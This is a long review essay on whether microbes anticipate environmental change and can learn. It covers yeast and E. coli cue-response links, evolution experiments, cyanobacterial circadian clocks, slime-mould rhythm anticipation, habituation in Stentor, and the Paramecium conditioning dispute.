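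*Natural Variation in Preparation for Nutrient Depletion Reveals a Cost–Benefit Tradeoff* describes 43 strains from many places and habitats, whose pauses ranged from zero to nine hours. BC187, which barely paused, began switching on its galactose genes three hours before the glucose ran out. YJM978, which paused for a long time, began 1.7 hours after it ran out. Among 15 strains followed closely, differences in starting time accounted for 83% of the variation in the length of the pause. Strains that began early were no faster at completing the switch.

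The yeast strain BC187 prepares to switch from glucose to galactose without a timer. When researchers kept both sugars at steady levels, its galactose genes stayed partly on, to a degree that depended on how much glucose there was. In a flask where cells are eating the glucose, a low level means it will soon be gone, so a response to the present level also works as preparation.

BC187's early response to galactose slows its growth while glucose remains, which counts against the objection that it is simply responding to food that is already there. At a steady low level of glucose, BC187 doubled 0.62 times an hour without galactose and 0.51 times with it. When it shared a flask with YJM978, it fell behind by 0.17 doublings an hour as the glucose ran low. After the glucose was gone, it gained 0.38 doublings an hour until YJM978 had also switched to galactose.

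The researchers also switched on the galactose genes directly, using a laboratory strain in which the genes respond to β-estradiol, a hormone that otherwise has no effect on yeast. This slowed growth in glucose but gave the cells an advantage when they moved to galactose, so the galactose genes very likely cause both the slower growth and the later advantage.

Selection can change how early yeast prepares. In an experiment by New and colleagues that the 2015 study builds on, yeast evolved to cope with sudden switches from glucose to maltose. The evolved strains kept their maltose genes partly on in glucose, which slowed their growth in glucose but shortened the pause after a switch. It is less clear why wild strains differ in how early they prepare. If selection explains the differences, strains from places where glucose often runs out before other sugars should prepare earlier.

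### Pathogens

Microbes that infect other organisms also meet conditions in a regular order. *Experimental Evolution of Anticipatory Regulation in Escherichia coli* lists several proposed cases, including *Burkholderia*, a group of bacteria that respond to crowding by preparing for the stress of stationary phase, when a culture stops growing. Crowding predicts this phase because a dense population soon uses up its food. The bacteria's own growth helps to cause the condition they prepare for, but a single cell can still use crowding as a sign of what is coming, whatever that cell does.

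*Salmonella* builds its flagella, the filaments it swims with, before it builds a syringe-like structure for injecting proteins into host cells. Regulators of the flagella also help switch on the genes for the syringe. This could be preparation for meeting a host cell, or one stage of construction could simply trigger the next. To tell these apart, researchers would need to test whether switching on the syringe genes early helps the bacteria in a host and slows them down elsewhere.

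### Evolving a new link in the laboratory

In the laboratory, researchers can pair a cue with a challenge that has no known natural connection to it. If a link between the two then evolves, the new pairing is the obvious explanation.

The yeast experiment in *Adaptive Prediction Emerges Over Short Evolutionary Time Scales* (2017) paired caffeine, at a dose that did not affect growth, with a chemical called 5-FOA. 5-FOA is harmless until an enzyme called Ura3 turns it into a poison. Yeast also uses Ura3 to make uracil, a building block of RNA. The easiest way for yeast to resist 5-FOA would be to lose Ura3, so the researchers grew the yeast without uracil between treatments to keep cells that lacked the enzyme from growing.

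Every ten generations, the yeast received caffeine and then a dose of the toxin 5-FOA that killed about 80% of the cells. Within 50 to 150 generations, cells survived the toxin better if they had received caffeine first.

The link between caffeine and protection from the toxin did not last. In *Autophagy as a Mechanism for Adaptive Prediction-Mediated Emergence of Drug Resistance*, Nivedita, Aitchison and Baliga (2021) report that cells with higher overall resistance to the toxin eventually took over in nearly all the lines. Cells that are always resistant gain little from a warning. In one line, caffeine gave protection between generations 50 and 200, but not at generation 250.

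Yeast seem able to evolve such a link in several ways. In some strains the researchers had attached Ura3 to a signal that can send it into peroxisomes, small compartments inside the cell. One of these lines evolved so that caffeine moved some of the Ura3 into the peroxisomes. That should keep the cell from making the poison, while leaving enough Ura3 outside to make uracil.

For the other lines, Nivedita and colleagues propose that caffeine came to trigger autophagy, a process in which a cell digests and recycles its own parts, often while growing more slowly. They tracked autophagy with a fluorescent sensor whose green part stops glowing when autophagy delivers it to an acidic compartment. Caffeine triggered autophagy in generations where it also protected the cells, but not in the original cells or after the link had disappeared.

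The genetic evidence is much weaker. The mutated genes were no more likely than other yeast genes to interact with the autophagy genes (p = 0.9), and neither were the genes whose activity had changed (p = 0.4). The researchers point out that autophagy interacts with 1,886 of yeast's 6,604 genes, so many mutations could affect it. That would explain why a link evolved so readily, but it makes the overlap poor evidence for this mechanism. A better test would be to block autophagy in the evolved cells and see whether caffeine still protects them.

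*Experimental Evolution of Anticipatory Regulation in Escherichia coli* reports a similar result in bacteria. For about 850 generations, three lines of *E. coli* alternated every 12 hours between rhamnose, a sugar, and paraquat, a chemical that causes oxidative stress. Three control lines received only rhamnose and three received only paraquat. The researchers chose a stress as the second condition because, in their mathematical model, a link was more likely to be beneficial when being unprepared was very harmful.

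By the end of the experiment, growing in rhamnose first helped all three alternating lines grow in paraquat, but none of the control lines. The researchers saw no advantage at 300 generations, and at 600 they saw it in two of the three alternating lines.

The statistical evidence for growth is uneven. The weakest significance level in the final comparison is a p-value below 0.15, although biologists usually require 0.05, and there were only three alternating lines. The evidence from the gene measurements is stronger. Rhamnose activated the promoter of *soxS*, a gene central to the defence against oxidative stress, in all three alternating lines, with p-values below 0.02, but not in the ancestor or the control lines.

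Nobody yet knows how rhamnose does this. The alternating lines had no mutations in the main regulators of the rhamnose genes or in *soxS* and its regulator. Each line had a different set of mutations elsewhere, several of them in genes that affect the activity of many other genes. Perhaps such mutations can connect two systems without a dedicated new link between them.

This success makes Mitchell's failure with maltose harder to explain. He suspected that simpler improvements had spread first, but the rhamnose lines still evolved a link even though they also acquired mutations in the gene for glycerol kinase, an enzyme for using glycerol. The penalty for being unprepared was not always small in his experiment either, since the heat shock initially killed half the cells.

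One likely reason is that the heat resistance his lines evolved did not depend on maltose. As with the yeast and 5-FOA, constant resistance would have made a warning less useful. His tests could also have missed a weak association. For the lactose genes, he looked for a colour change in colonies growing on maltose, a fairly crude measure. All eight strains he sequenced had the same mutation in glycerol kinase, so cells may have spread from one line to another.

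Mitchell reported his failure in a thesis, and similar failures may well have gone unpublished. An earlier attempt in yeast paired two stresses whose effects were hard to separate, according to the rhamnose study. The two successes show that new links can evolve within a few hundred generations, but not how often this happens.

### Sugars that don't fit the prediction

*Understanding the Formation and Mechanism of Anticipatory Responses in Escherichia coli* (Rai, Kim and Tagkopoulos, 2022) reports a later, broader test of whether the gut has shaped gene regulation in *E. coli*. The researchers chose seven carbon sources (six sugars and a fatty acid) whose levels change along the mammalian intestine. They used these gradients to predict which carbon sources should switch on the genes for using which others. They then grew *E. coli* on each carbon source and measured its gene activity.

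The measurements matched 67% of the predicted anticipatory responses. This figure is hard to judge without knowing how often a random set of predictions would match. The researchers compare it with "random" responses, in which a food from lower in the gut switches on genes for one from higher up, but there are only three such cases.

Some of the mismatches could come from errors in the map of the gut, which would produce mismatches even if the bacteria were perfectly adapted. The team found few studies of these gradients, so they combined results from different animals, apparently including rats, calves and premature pigs. Where nobody had measured the food itself, they used the amounts or activity of enzymes instead.

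The researchers looked closely at one mismatch, in which galactose turned down the maltose genes of *E. coli*. It should have switched them on, because galactose is most plentiful near the start of the intestine and maltose near the end. To see whether *E. coli* could evolve the expected response, the researchers used a chemical to cause random mutations and screened 455 colonies. In 31 of them, galactose raised the activity of the maltose genes.

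The team identified the mutation responsible in three mutants. Two were in the gene for CRP, a protein that regulates many other genes, and one was in the promoter of *malT*, the gene for a regulator of the maltose system. When they repaired these mutations, galactose turned the maltose genes down again. A single mutation can therefore reverse the response, so difficulty in producing the link probably doesn't explain its absence.

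The three mutants then competed with normal *E. coli* in a medium with both sugars. They were 12 to 20% less fit, whether the maltose arrived together with the galactose or an hour later. Rai and colleagues conclude that *E. coli* lacks the link because the harm from making maltose proteins in galactose outweighs the benefit.

That is plausible, and it agrees with the reasoning that acting on even a reliable cue can do more harm than good. But the experiment doesn't isolate the disadvantage of the link. Chemical mutagenesis usually causes several mutations at once, and a change in CRP affects much more than maltose. The researchers had also deleted another gene, *lacZ*, from the mutants to tell the colonies apart by colour. Running the same competition with the repaired strains would show how much of the loss came from the link. An hour's warning may also be too short to help much if the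 gap in the gut is closer to three hours.

### Are the ecological explanations fitted afterwards?

A sceptic could say that biologists first find a link between two responses and then look for a sequence of conditions in nature that would explain it. *E. coli* and yeast meet so many conditions, in so many orders, that a suitable sequence is usually easy to find.

The galactose result shows that this worry is serious. Mitchell found that galactose did not prepare *E. coli* for maltose, and took this as evidence that the response to lactose was specific to the natural cue. On Rai and colleagues' map, galactose also comes before maltose, so a very similar finding counts as a failed prediction. The two interpretations can't both be right, though each is reasonable given the picture of the gut it assumes.

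The evidence from yeast has a similar problem. Mitchell used osmotic stress as a control that should not protect against oxidative stress. Yet he also says that fermentation starts in very sugary grape juice, which puts yeast under osmotic stress. *Natural variation in yeast reveals multiple paths for acquiring higher stress resistance* gives a similar order for wild yeast in broken fruit, with osmotic stress first, then ethanol, then oxidative stress. If that order shaped the response, osmotic stress should also trigger protection against oxidative stress. It may come too early to do so, or the salt used in the experiment may be a poor substitute for sugar, but explanations like these are easy to add once the result is known.

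Predictions made in advance are harder to adjust in this way. Rai and colleagues derived theirs from the gut map, and a third failed, so the idea could at least be refuted. Mitchell's model correctly predicted that lactose would partly switch on the maltose genes. This was a weaker test, because the model allowed a wide range of values for the benefits and drawbacks, and other researchers had already seen some response to lactose in a different strain.

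Evolution experiments are the best answer to the sceptic because the researchers choose the order of events. New links appeared when they paired caffeine with 5-FOA and rhamnose with paraquat. Existing links weakened when *E. coli* received lactose without maltose, or warmth followed by more oxygen instead of less. These results show that selection can build and weaken such links, but not that selection in the gut or the wine vat produced the ones microbes already have.

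To test whether the order of past stresses shaped how microbes respond, researchers need better measurements of what microbes meet in the wild and in what order. They also need to compare strains with different histories. Mitchell suggests comparing yeasts used for different drinks. Champagne, for example, ferments at low temperatures and reaches high levels of ethanol. If the order of stresses shaped the response, exposure to heat should protect champagne yeast against oxidative stress less than it protects yeasts from warmer fermentations, but exposure to ethanol should still protect it well.

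## Anticipation by internal clock

In the cases so far, a signal from outside the cell, such as heat, a sugar or a dose of caffeine, came before the change. An organism can also prepare without such a signal by keeping time, but only for changes that come on schedule, such as sunrise. *Environmental fluctuations and their effects on microbial communities, populations and individuals* contrasts daily light and seasonal temperature, which are fairly predictable, with the patches of food that bacteria meet sporadically in the sea and in soil.

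Sunrise is especially important to cyanobacteria, which live by photosynthesis. The review *Cyanobacterial Circadian Clock* describes how they start making more of their photosynthetic machinery just before dawn. *Synechococcus elongatus*, the species in most of this research, takes at least five or six hours to double, so if it began making a stable protein at sunrise, it would have only half the full amount around midday.

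### How to tell that a rhythm is internal

A cell that is active by day and quiet at night could simply be responding to light. Jabbur and Johnson (2025), in *Could photoperiodic responses have evolved before the emergence of circadian clocks?*, give three criteria for a circadian clock, an internal clock with a period of about a day:

- The rhythm continues in constant conditions, with a period of roughly 24 hours.
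- Cycles of light and dark can reset it. Without this, a clock with a 25-hour period would run an hour later each day.
- Its period stays close to 24 hours at different temperatures, within limits. Many chemical reactions run at least twice as fast when the temperature rises by 10 °C, and a clock that did the same would get through two cycles a day.

A simpler timer works like an hourglass. For example, a substance might start to build up at dusk and trigger a response when it reaches a certain level. Such a timer could prepare a cell for dawn, but it would stop in constant conditions because nothing would restart it. The bacterium *Rhodobacter sphaeroides* appears to have a timer of this kind.

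### Three proteins that keep time

The clock of *S. elongatus* consists of three proteins, KaiA, KaiB and KaiC (*kai* is Japanese for "cycle"). Six copies of KaiC, the central component, form a double ring, and each copy has two sites that can carry a phosphate group.

During the day, KaiA binds to KaiC and stimulates it to attach phosphates to itself, first at one site and then at the other. By about dusk, most of the KaiC carries both phosphates, which changes its shape so that KaiB can bind. KaiB binds slowly because it must first refold into a different shape. Together, KaiB and KaiC then capture KaiA. Without free KaiA, KaiC loses its phosphates over the night, in the order it gained them. KaiB then detaches and frees KaiA, and the cycle restarts.

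This is negative feedback with a long delay, so KaiC overshoots in each direction instead of settling at a steady level. Capturing KaiA also keeps the KaiC molecules in step, because those running late lose their KaiA along with the rest.

The three proteins keep oscillating in a test tube if researchers add magnesium and ATP, the molecule that cells use as fuel (Kim, Kaur and colleagues, 2020, *The Circadian Clock*). The timekeeping therefore doesn't depend on switching genes on and off. In the cell, other proteins relay the state of KaiC to a transcription factor, RpaA, which adjusts the activity of many genes.

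Light resets the clock partly through the cell's energy supply, which falls in the dark. *The cyanobacterial circadian clock follows midday in vivo and in vitro* (2017) reports that the clock stays aligned with midday as day length changes, both in cells and in the test tube. *Environmental and molecular noise buffering by the cyanobacterial clock in individual cells* points out that a clock should follow the seasons but not be disrupted by a cloudy day.

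### Clocks in competition

If a clock is useful because it matches the day, a strain whose clock fits the light cycle should outgrow one whose clock doesn't. *Resonating circadian clocks enhance fitness in cyanobacteria* (Ouyang, Andersson and colleagues, 1998) tested this by growing strains of *S. elongatus* in pairs, in mixed cultures, for many generations. The normal strain has a period of about 25 hours, and the mutants had periods of about 22 and 30 hours.

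The 22-hour mutant won in cycles of 11 hours of light and 11 of darkness, and the 30-hour mutant won with 15 hours of each. With 12 hours of each, the normal strain beat both mutants. Every cycle was light half the time, so the amount of light can't explain the results. The mutations also can't simply have made the cells sickly, because each mutant beat the normal strain when the cycle matched its own period.

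Light can reset a clock whose period is wrong, but the clock then tends to run early or late relative to the light. A cell with a slow clock might start preparing for dawn after it has already come. In their review *Evaluating the Adaptive Fitness of Circadian Clocks and their Evolution*, Jabbur, Dani and colleagues (2024) argue that selection acts mainly on how well the clock aligns with the light cycle. They also point out that the strains grew equally fast in separate flasks. The disadvantage appeared only when the strains competed, and the experiment doesn't show what a mistimed cell does badly.

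In 2004 Woelfle and colleagues grew the normal strain in competition with one that had no working clock. The clockless strain lost rapidly in a cycle of 12 hours of light and 12 of darkness, but in constant light it grew slightly better than the normal strain. Vanderbilt University's *Testing the fitness of biological clocks* (2004) suggests that in constant light, cells with a clock may shut down photosynthesis for a night that doesn't come, which would count as a false alarm in Mitchell's equation.

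Longer experiments have had mixed results on what happens to a clock when there is no day-night cycle to anticipate. *Mutations in the circadian cycle drive adaptive plasticity in cyanobacteria* reports that after 1,200 generations in continuous light, mutations in circadian control had produced a strain with much higher fitness. But fruit flies still had working clocks after more than 600 generations in constant light. This may be because their clocks also coordinate processes inside the body, or because 600 generations is too few to lose them.

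### Day length as a warning of winter

The air is coldest about one month after the shortest day of the year, and water about two months after, so short days are a good cue that cold is coming. A cell can detect heat or lactose at a single moment, but to detect day length it needs some way to measure how long the light or the darkness lasts.

In *Bacteria can anticipate the seasons* (2024), Jabbur, Bratton and Johnson tested whether *S. elongatus* uses day length as a seasonal cue. They kept cells at 30 °C for eight days, with 8, 12 or 16 hours of light a day, then put them on ice and counted how many could still form colonies. Cells from short days survived two to three times better than the others. Day length made no difference to cells without the three *kai* genes.

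Cells on short days also receive less light in total, so the team repeated the experiment at half and at twice the usual brightness. Dimmer light generally improved survival, but cells from short days survived better than cells from long days at every brightness.

The protection probably comes in part from the cell membrane, whose fats stiffen in the cold. Short days increased the share of desaturated fats, which stay fluid at lower temperatures. A day at 20 °C increased that share by about as much in cells kept on 12 hours of light.

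A single short day had no effect, and the full response took at least four. The cells went through about three generations in that time, so the ones that benefited were descendants of those exposed to the first short days. Quanta Magazine's *Even a Single Bacterial Cell Can Sense the Seasons Changing* (2024) reports that Johnson compared them to monarch butterflies, which fly south for the winter and leave the return journey to their offspring. Nobody yet knows how the cells pass on the count of short days. After 24 hours of constant light, without the short-day cue, the remaining advantage was no longer statistically significant.

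The cold resistance could be a by-product of coping with long nights, when a photosynthetic cell runs short of energy. Genes that became more active on short days tended to be ones that cold or salt also activates, which would fit a general stress response. The clockless cells count against this explanation, because they went through the same long nights without gaining extra resistance. But deleting the clock disturbs many other genes, so their lack of resistance may have another cause. Jabbur told Quanta Magazine that the clock seems necessary for the response but may not be what encodes day length.

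The experiment measured survival, which Jabbur, Dani and colleagues warn in their review is not the same as reproductive success. Mitchell's third test requires that responding to short days harm cells when no cold follows, and no one has shown this. A competition between responding and non-responding strains, with and without a cold spell after the short days, would measure both reproductive success and this harm. So far the evidence comes from one species.

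### A slime mould and the missing dry spell

Circadian clocks have a built-in period, but the slime mould *Physarum polycephalum* seems able to pick up a new period within hours. In its feeding stage it is a plasmodium, a single cell that has millions of nuclei and can spread over hundreds of square centimetres.

In *Amoebae Anticipate Periodic Events*, Saigusa, Tero and colleagues (2008) let pieces of plasmodium crawl along narrow lanes in warm, humid air and measured their progress every ten minutes. Three times, at equal intervals, they made the air cooler and drier for ten minutes, and the plasmodia slowed down. They then kept the air warm and humid. Many plasmodia slowed down again when the next cool, dry spell would have come.

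The team tried seven intervals, from 30 to 90 minutes. Most of the data are for 60 minutes, with 121 trials:

| Slowdowns at the expected times | Share of plasmodia |
|---|---|
| None | 40% |
| One | 30% |
| Two | 20% |
| Three | 10% |

Overall, about 40 to 50% of plasmodia reached their lowest speed at the expected time, not slightly earlier or later, and the share was roughly similar for all the intervals. With six readings an hour, the lowest would fall on any given reading by chance about a sixth of the time. With three readings, as in the 30-minute interval, it would do so about a third of the time, so the results there are less impressive. Average speeds are better evidence. Across 43 plasmodia, speed dropped significantly at the first expected pulse, and the researchers compared them with 39 controls that had not received the series.

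After the slowdowns had faded, a single new dry pulse could bring them back. Depending on when this pulse came, 33 to 63% of plasmodia slowed down again an hour later. This looks like recall, because a single pulse contains no interval. But the slowdowns returned only with the 60-minute interval, not with 40 or 80 minutes, and Saigusa and colleagues say it is unclear whether *Physarum* can really recall a rhythm.

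### An explanation without stored intervals

Saigusa and colleagues explain the behaviour with a model in which the plasmodium contains many chemical oscillators with different natural frequencies. Each has a phase θ, its position in its cycle, which runs from 0 to 1 and changes as

dθ/dt = ω + εH(t) sin(2πθ) + noise

Here ω is the oscillator's own frequency, ε is the strength of the stimulus, and H(t) is 1 during a dry pulse and 0 otherwise. An oscillator promotes movement most at θ = 0 and least at θ = ½. During a pulse, the middle term pushes every oscillator towards θ = ½, so the plasmodium slows down.

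At first the oscillators are at random phases and their effects average out. An oscillator whose period matches the interval between pulses is at the same point in its cycle each time a pulse arrives, so the effects of the pulses add up. After three pulses, most oscillators with that period are in step. They return to the slow phase together when the fourth pulse would have come, and the plasmodium slows down even though no pulse arrives.

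Groups with slightly different frequencies then drift out of phase, and the slowdowns fade. But oscillators of the same frequency are still in step, so one later pulse can line the groups up again. In the model, noise is needed only to eventually erase this synchrony within each group.

The model involves no learning in the usual sense, because it doesn't form a new link between two events or store the number 60. The pulses align existing oscillators whose periods match the interval between pulses. But the plasmodium's behaviour changes because of its experience, so a broad definition of learning would still cover it.

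It is less certain that *Physarum* has the right oscillators. The fluid inside it flows back and forth about every one to five minutes (Reid, 2023, *Thoughts from the forest floor*), which is much too fast. Saigusa and colleagues infer slower oscillators from irregular movements on timescales from a second to a day, but such movements can arise without distinct oscillators. Rival models include one in *A mathematical model for period-memorizing behavior in Physarum plasmodium* (2009) and another based on an electronic circuit whose resistance depends on its past.

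The closest thing to a replication uses a different organism and stimulus, and much shorter intervals. In *Anticipation of periodic events influences cell motility in amoeba proteus*, Mueller, Martin and colleagues (2026) exposed 21 amoebae to four flashes of blue light, with 60 to 100 seconds of darkness between them. The light slows the flow of fluid inside the cell. When a fifth flash was due but didn't come, the flow slowed by more than 20% in 19 of the 21 cells.

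Mueller and colleagues also report that about 30% of the cells slowed at all three of the missing flashes, and conclude that these cells retained the rhythm for several minutes. That claim is weaker, because 8 of the 21 cells passed the 20% mark at the second missing flash, and in their data the same number passed it in the second half of the baseline recording, before any flash. The study also had no control cells that received a single flash, so the first slowdown could be a delayed after-effect of the light. The varied intervals make a fixed delay less likely, but only four to eight cells were tested at each interval.

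Saigusa and colleagues acknowledge that *Physarum* rarely meets cycles of 30 to 90 minutes in nature. They take its response to them as a sign of a general ability to learn rhythms, but it could equally be a side effect of having oscillators for other purposes, such as moving fluid around. Nobody has shown that slowing down before a dry pulse helps the plasmodium, so the behaviour may not count as anticipation.

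### What a clock encodes

The state of a circadian clock carries information about the time of day, but not about what happens at that time. KaiC goes through the same cycle in a test tube, where there is nothing to prepare for. In the cell, how the cell prepares depends on which genes the clock switches on at each phase, and selection produced those connections. With different connections, the same clock could prepare the cell for something else.

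A clock also runs as usual until light or darkness resets it, even when the expected change isn't coming. This is why cells in constant light go on preparing for night. A cue, in contrast, can be absent on days when the change isn't coming.

The clock only predicts events, since none of its states represents what would happen if the cell acted differently. The same is true of the oscillators proposed for *Physarum*, even though their rhythm comes from the plasmodium's recent past. They could reproduce the timing of the dry pulses, but no part of them represents what dry air does to a slime mould or whether slowing down would help.

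## Inherited prediction and learning within a lifetime

A slime mould can change its behaviour within hours of a few pulses of dry air. Bacteria and yeast have evolved links between cues and responses that change only over many generations, although biologists often describe these links using terms from animal learning.

Fernando, Liekens and colleagues (2008), in *Molecular circuits for associative learning in single-celled organisms*, explain why this is only an analogy. A dog salivates at the smell of food without training, a response that selection can build. It salivates at the sound of a bell only after hearing the bell before meals, so that response depends on the individual dog's experience. Fernando and colleagues put the response of *E. coli* to warming in the same class as the dog's response to the smell of food.

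The analogy is closest when a prediction stops being true. If the bell no longer brings food, the dog stops salivating, which psychologists call extinction. When maltose stopped following lactose, the link between the two in *E. coli* also faded. But the dog itself gives up an expectation, whereas the bacteria with the old link were probably just outnumbered by others.

### What an individual gains by learning

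Learning is useful when the best cue changes within a lifetime or differs from one lifetime to the next. In an example from Fernando and colleagues, signal A predicts a resource at some times in a bacterium's life and signal B predicts it at others. A fixed response to either signal would sometimes be wrong, but a cell that could learn which signal currently predicts the resource would make the necessary proteins only when they were likely to be useful.

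Mitchell's equation gives a rough idea of how much learning could help. With the values used earlier, preparing is beneficial on average if the later condition follows the cue more than a third of the time. Suppose that it follows 60% of the time in half of all lifetimes and never in the other half. An individual that always prepares gains 0.032 per cue in the first kind of life and loses 0.040 in the second, an average loss of 0.004. Selection would therefore favour ignoring the cue. An individual that could learn which kind of life it was in would prepare only in the first kind and gain 0.016 per cue on average, minus what it lost to early mistakes and to the machinery for learning.

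For a bacterium, the drawbacks of learning may outweigh the benefits. Fernando and colleagues suggest that the machinery for learning may be too great a burden on the cell, or that bacteria may rarely meet conditions in which learning helps. A cell that divides every half hour also has little time to collect evidence and then use it.

### Telling association from simpler changes

The simplest kinds of learning involve a single stimulus. In habituation, the response to a repeated harmless stimulus declines. In sensitization, the response grows after repeated or intense stimulation. Fernando and colleagues give the example of bacteria that respond more strongly to a phosphate shortage after an earlier one. Georgia Tech's *Bacteria Can Learn and Form Memories Without a Brain* describes bacteria that adapt to past experience and store memories across generations. Such effects of past exposure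 need not involve a relation between two things.

OpenStax's *Implicit Memories*, a textbook chapter, divides associative learning into classical, or Pavlovian, conditioning and operant conditioning, in which an animal learns a relation between its own action and an outcome. In classical conditioning, the experimenter pairs a fairly neutral stimulus, such as a light, with one that already matters to the animal, such as a shock. If the animal later reacts to the light alone as it would to danger, it may have learned that the light predicts the shock.

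It may also simply be jumpy. A shock can strengthen an animal's existing reaction to light, which is sensitization. It can also make the animal react to almost anything, including stimuli that it used to ignore, and psychologists call this pseudo-conditioning. Neither requires the light and the shock to have come together, so experimenters compare several groups and test all of them with the light alone:

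| Group | Training | What a stronger response to light would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Paired | Light, then shock | Association, if the other groups don't show it |
| Unpaired | The same lights and shocks, at separate times | Sensitization or pseudo-conditioning |
| Shock only | Shocks without light | Sensitization or pseudo-conditioning |
| Light only | Light without shocks | An effect of repeated light |

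The unpaired group has a flaw, because its members could learn that light means safety. The psychologist Robert Rescorla therefore proposed a "truly random" control, in which the shock is equally likely with and without the light. What matters on this view is the contingency,

P(shock | light) − P(shock | no light)

which is zero in the random group, even though some lights and shocks coincide by chance.

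In experiments on single cells, simpler changes in behavior can easily be mistaken for associative learning. Gershman, Balbi and colleagues (2021) review a century of these experiments in *Reconsidering the evidence for learning in single cells*. In one series, *Paramecium*, a cell that swims by beating hairs called cilia, got faster at escaping from a narrow tube by swimming down, and seemed to have learned that swimming down brought relief. But when Hinkle and Wood gave a related organism, *Stentor*, a tube with its exit at the top, the cells still swam down more and more often, even though this did not lead them out.

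### Habituation in *Stentor* and *Physarum*

*Stentor* is a trumpet-shaped cell, up to about a millimetre long, that anchors itself in ponds and filters food from the water. Around 1900 the zoologist Herbert Spencer Jennings irritated *Stentor roeselii* repeatedly and saw it bend away, reverse its cilia, contract and finally let go and leave. Later researchers failed to reproduce this and largely discredited him, but they had used a different species. A 2019 study that used *S. roeselii* supported his account.

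Most recent work uses *Stentor coeruleus*, which contracts into a ball when something jolts it. A contracted cell can't feed, so ignoring harmless jolts is useful. In the experiments in *A quantitative portrait of habituation in Stentor coeruleus*, a device tapped a dish from below 60 times, at intervals of one, two or three minutes, then another 60 times after a rest of one to five hours. The researchers recorded 100 cells under each of the 12 combinations.

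With taps a minute apart, a typical cell's chance of contracting halved after about 11 taps, though the number ranged from about 3 to 27 across individual cells. Tiredness is an unlikely explanation, because cells that contracted more readily at the start did not habituate sooner. In experiments published in 1969, David Wood had also found that habituation depended on the number and pattern of taps, not on how often a cell had contracted.

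When the second series of taps began after an hour's rest, the cells had recovered to about 70% of their initial responsiveness. They then fell to half of that new level in 36% fewer taps than in the first series. Animals also relearn faster than they learn. But one of the paper's reviewers had long suspected that *Stentor* only seemed to relearn faster because the cells hadn't fully recovered.

To test this, the researchers plotted how fast each cell's response was falling against its current strength. If the cells were only continuing their habituation from the first series, the curves for the two series would overlap. The curves differed in all 12 conditions, which convinced the reviewer. *Stentor* therefore seems to have a second, slower memory that affects how fast it habituates. But the curves come from a fitted model, not directly from the contractions, and the researchers agreed to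 soften their claims about how this memory fades.

Researchers only partly understand how *Stentor* stores either memory. UCSF's *No Brain Required* (2026) likens the cell's molecular machinery to that of neurons. In animals, drugs that block protein synthesis usually interfere with lasting memories, but *Molecular pathways for learning in the single-cell Stentor coeruleus* (2026) reports that two such drugs made *Stentor* habituate faster, which doesn't fit the comparison with neurons.

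The slime mould *Physarum* is better known for finding its way through mazes than for habituation. Reid points out that the maze experiments test navigation and not learning, since no individual had to solve the same maze twice. The evidence for habituation comes from an experiment that Romain Boisseau, David Vogel and Audrey Dussutour published in 2016. Plasmodia had to cross a bridge of agar gel to reach food, and for some of them the bridge contained quinine or caffeine, which they normally avoid.

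At first the plasmodia hesitated and crossed slowly. After five days of crossings, they were about as fast as plasmodia that had always had a plain bridge. After two days without the bitter substance, they hesitated again. Plasmodia habituated to quinine still hesitated at caffeine, and vice versa, so they had not become generally bolder or too weak to react. Sensory adaptation is harder to exclude, because a plasmodium that had only become less able to detect quinine would behave the same way.

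### A circuit that habituates

Pla-Mauri and Solé (2026), in *Engineering Basal Cognition*, designed gene circuits that would habituate, using well-known parts from bacteria. In their basic design, a signal x enters the cell and binds a receptor X. The pair switches on two genes, one for a fluorescent output protein G and one for a repressor I, which blocks the gene for G. In their model the amounts change as

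dI/dt = α·f(Xx) − γI

dG/dt = β·f(Xx)/(1 + I²) − λG

Here f rises from 0 towards 1 as the signal gets stronger, α and β set the rates of production, and γ and λ set the rates at which the repressor and the output are lost. The circuit's memory depends on the difference between γ and λ. In the paper's example, γ is 0.01, λ is 1, and a pulse of signal lasting one unit of time arrives every ten units. Between pulses, almost all the output disappears but the repressor loses only about 9%, so the repressor builds up and each pulse produces less output than the one before. When the pulses stop, the repressor slowly decays and the response recovers.

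Making the repressor faster strengthens habituation but also lowers the peak response, so a cell with this circuit couldn't have both a strong first response and very strong habituation. A few changes to the wiring make the circuit sensitize instead. In that version, the repressor shuts off a second repressor that limits the supply of receptors, so each pulse acts on more receptors than the last. If a circuit combines habituation and sensitization, its response to a repeated signal first grows and then shrinks.

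These circuits exist only as simulations, but they show that a very simple circuit can habituate. *Stentor* must use a different mechanism, because drugs that block protein synthesis speed up its habituation. In the simulations, the memory is a newly made protein, so the same drugs would stop it from building up. The basic circuit also has only one slow component, so it cannot store a separate memory that makes relearning faster.

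### Gelber's *Paramecium*

The longest dispute about association in single cells began with Beatrice Gelber, a psychologist who started training *Paramecium aurelia* as a graduate student at Indiana University. In an experiment published in 1952, she dipped a wire into a small culture for 15 seconds at a time, and on every third dip she coated it with bacteria, which *Paramecium* eats. After training, more cells clung to a clean wire than before, and more than in an untrained group. A group exposed only to the clean wire showed no such change.

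Gelber then tested how long the effect lasted. Cells still clung to the wire three hours after training if she had spaced the trials out, but not if she had run them close together. She later reported that the effect lasted up to 12 hours, long enough for a *Paramecium* to divide several times.

Gershman and colleagues note that bees and humans also remember better after spaced training. That similarity is weak evidence for association, because much simpler systems can respond to spacing. Another of Pla-Mauri and Solé's simulated circuits, a chain of three proteins, receives only one kind of signal and so cannot form associations, yet its peak output is higher when the same total signal arrives in spaced pulses.

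Donald Jensen, another psychologist who worked with *Paramecium*, argued in 1957 that Gelber's training had changed the culture rather than the cells. Coated wires leave bacteria behind, and the cells may gather there because bacteria are their food. He found many bacteria near the wire after training and few farther away. He also showed that adding bacteria made cells attach to the bottom of the slide, though he used no wire in that experiment.

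Gelber replied that she routinely stirred the culture between trials and that Jensen had used far higher concentrations of bacteria. Jensen answered that her stirring was too gentle to disperse the bacteria. They also disagreed about what such an organism could do. Gelber compared *Paramecium* to a hungry dog, while Jensen compared it to an earthworm that happens to crawl into rich soil. His comparison didn't help his case, because there was already good evidence that worms can learn.

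Katz and Deterline then repeated Gelber's experiment and got her result. But when they stirred the culture vigorously after the last training trial, the cells no longer gathered at the wire. They concluded that leftover bacteria had been attracting the cells. Most later reviewers dismissed Gelber's work on similar grounds.

Gershman and colleagues interpret the stirring result differently. They argue that stirring spreads bacteria everywhere, so the wire no longer predicts where food is, and animals respond less to a cue when it becomes less predictive. Their explanation is possible, but the stirring happened only once, after training, whereas experimenters usually make a cue less predictive over many trials. Vigorous stirring could also disturb the cells directly, and the psychologist James McConnell remarked that even a well-trained rat might not run its maze just after being shaken.

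Gelber's own finding that trained cells did not approach the wire in the dark helps her case more. If they had been following the scent of leftover bacteria, darkness should have made little difference, unless it also changed how they swam.

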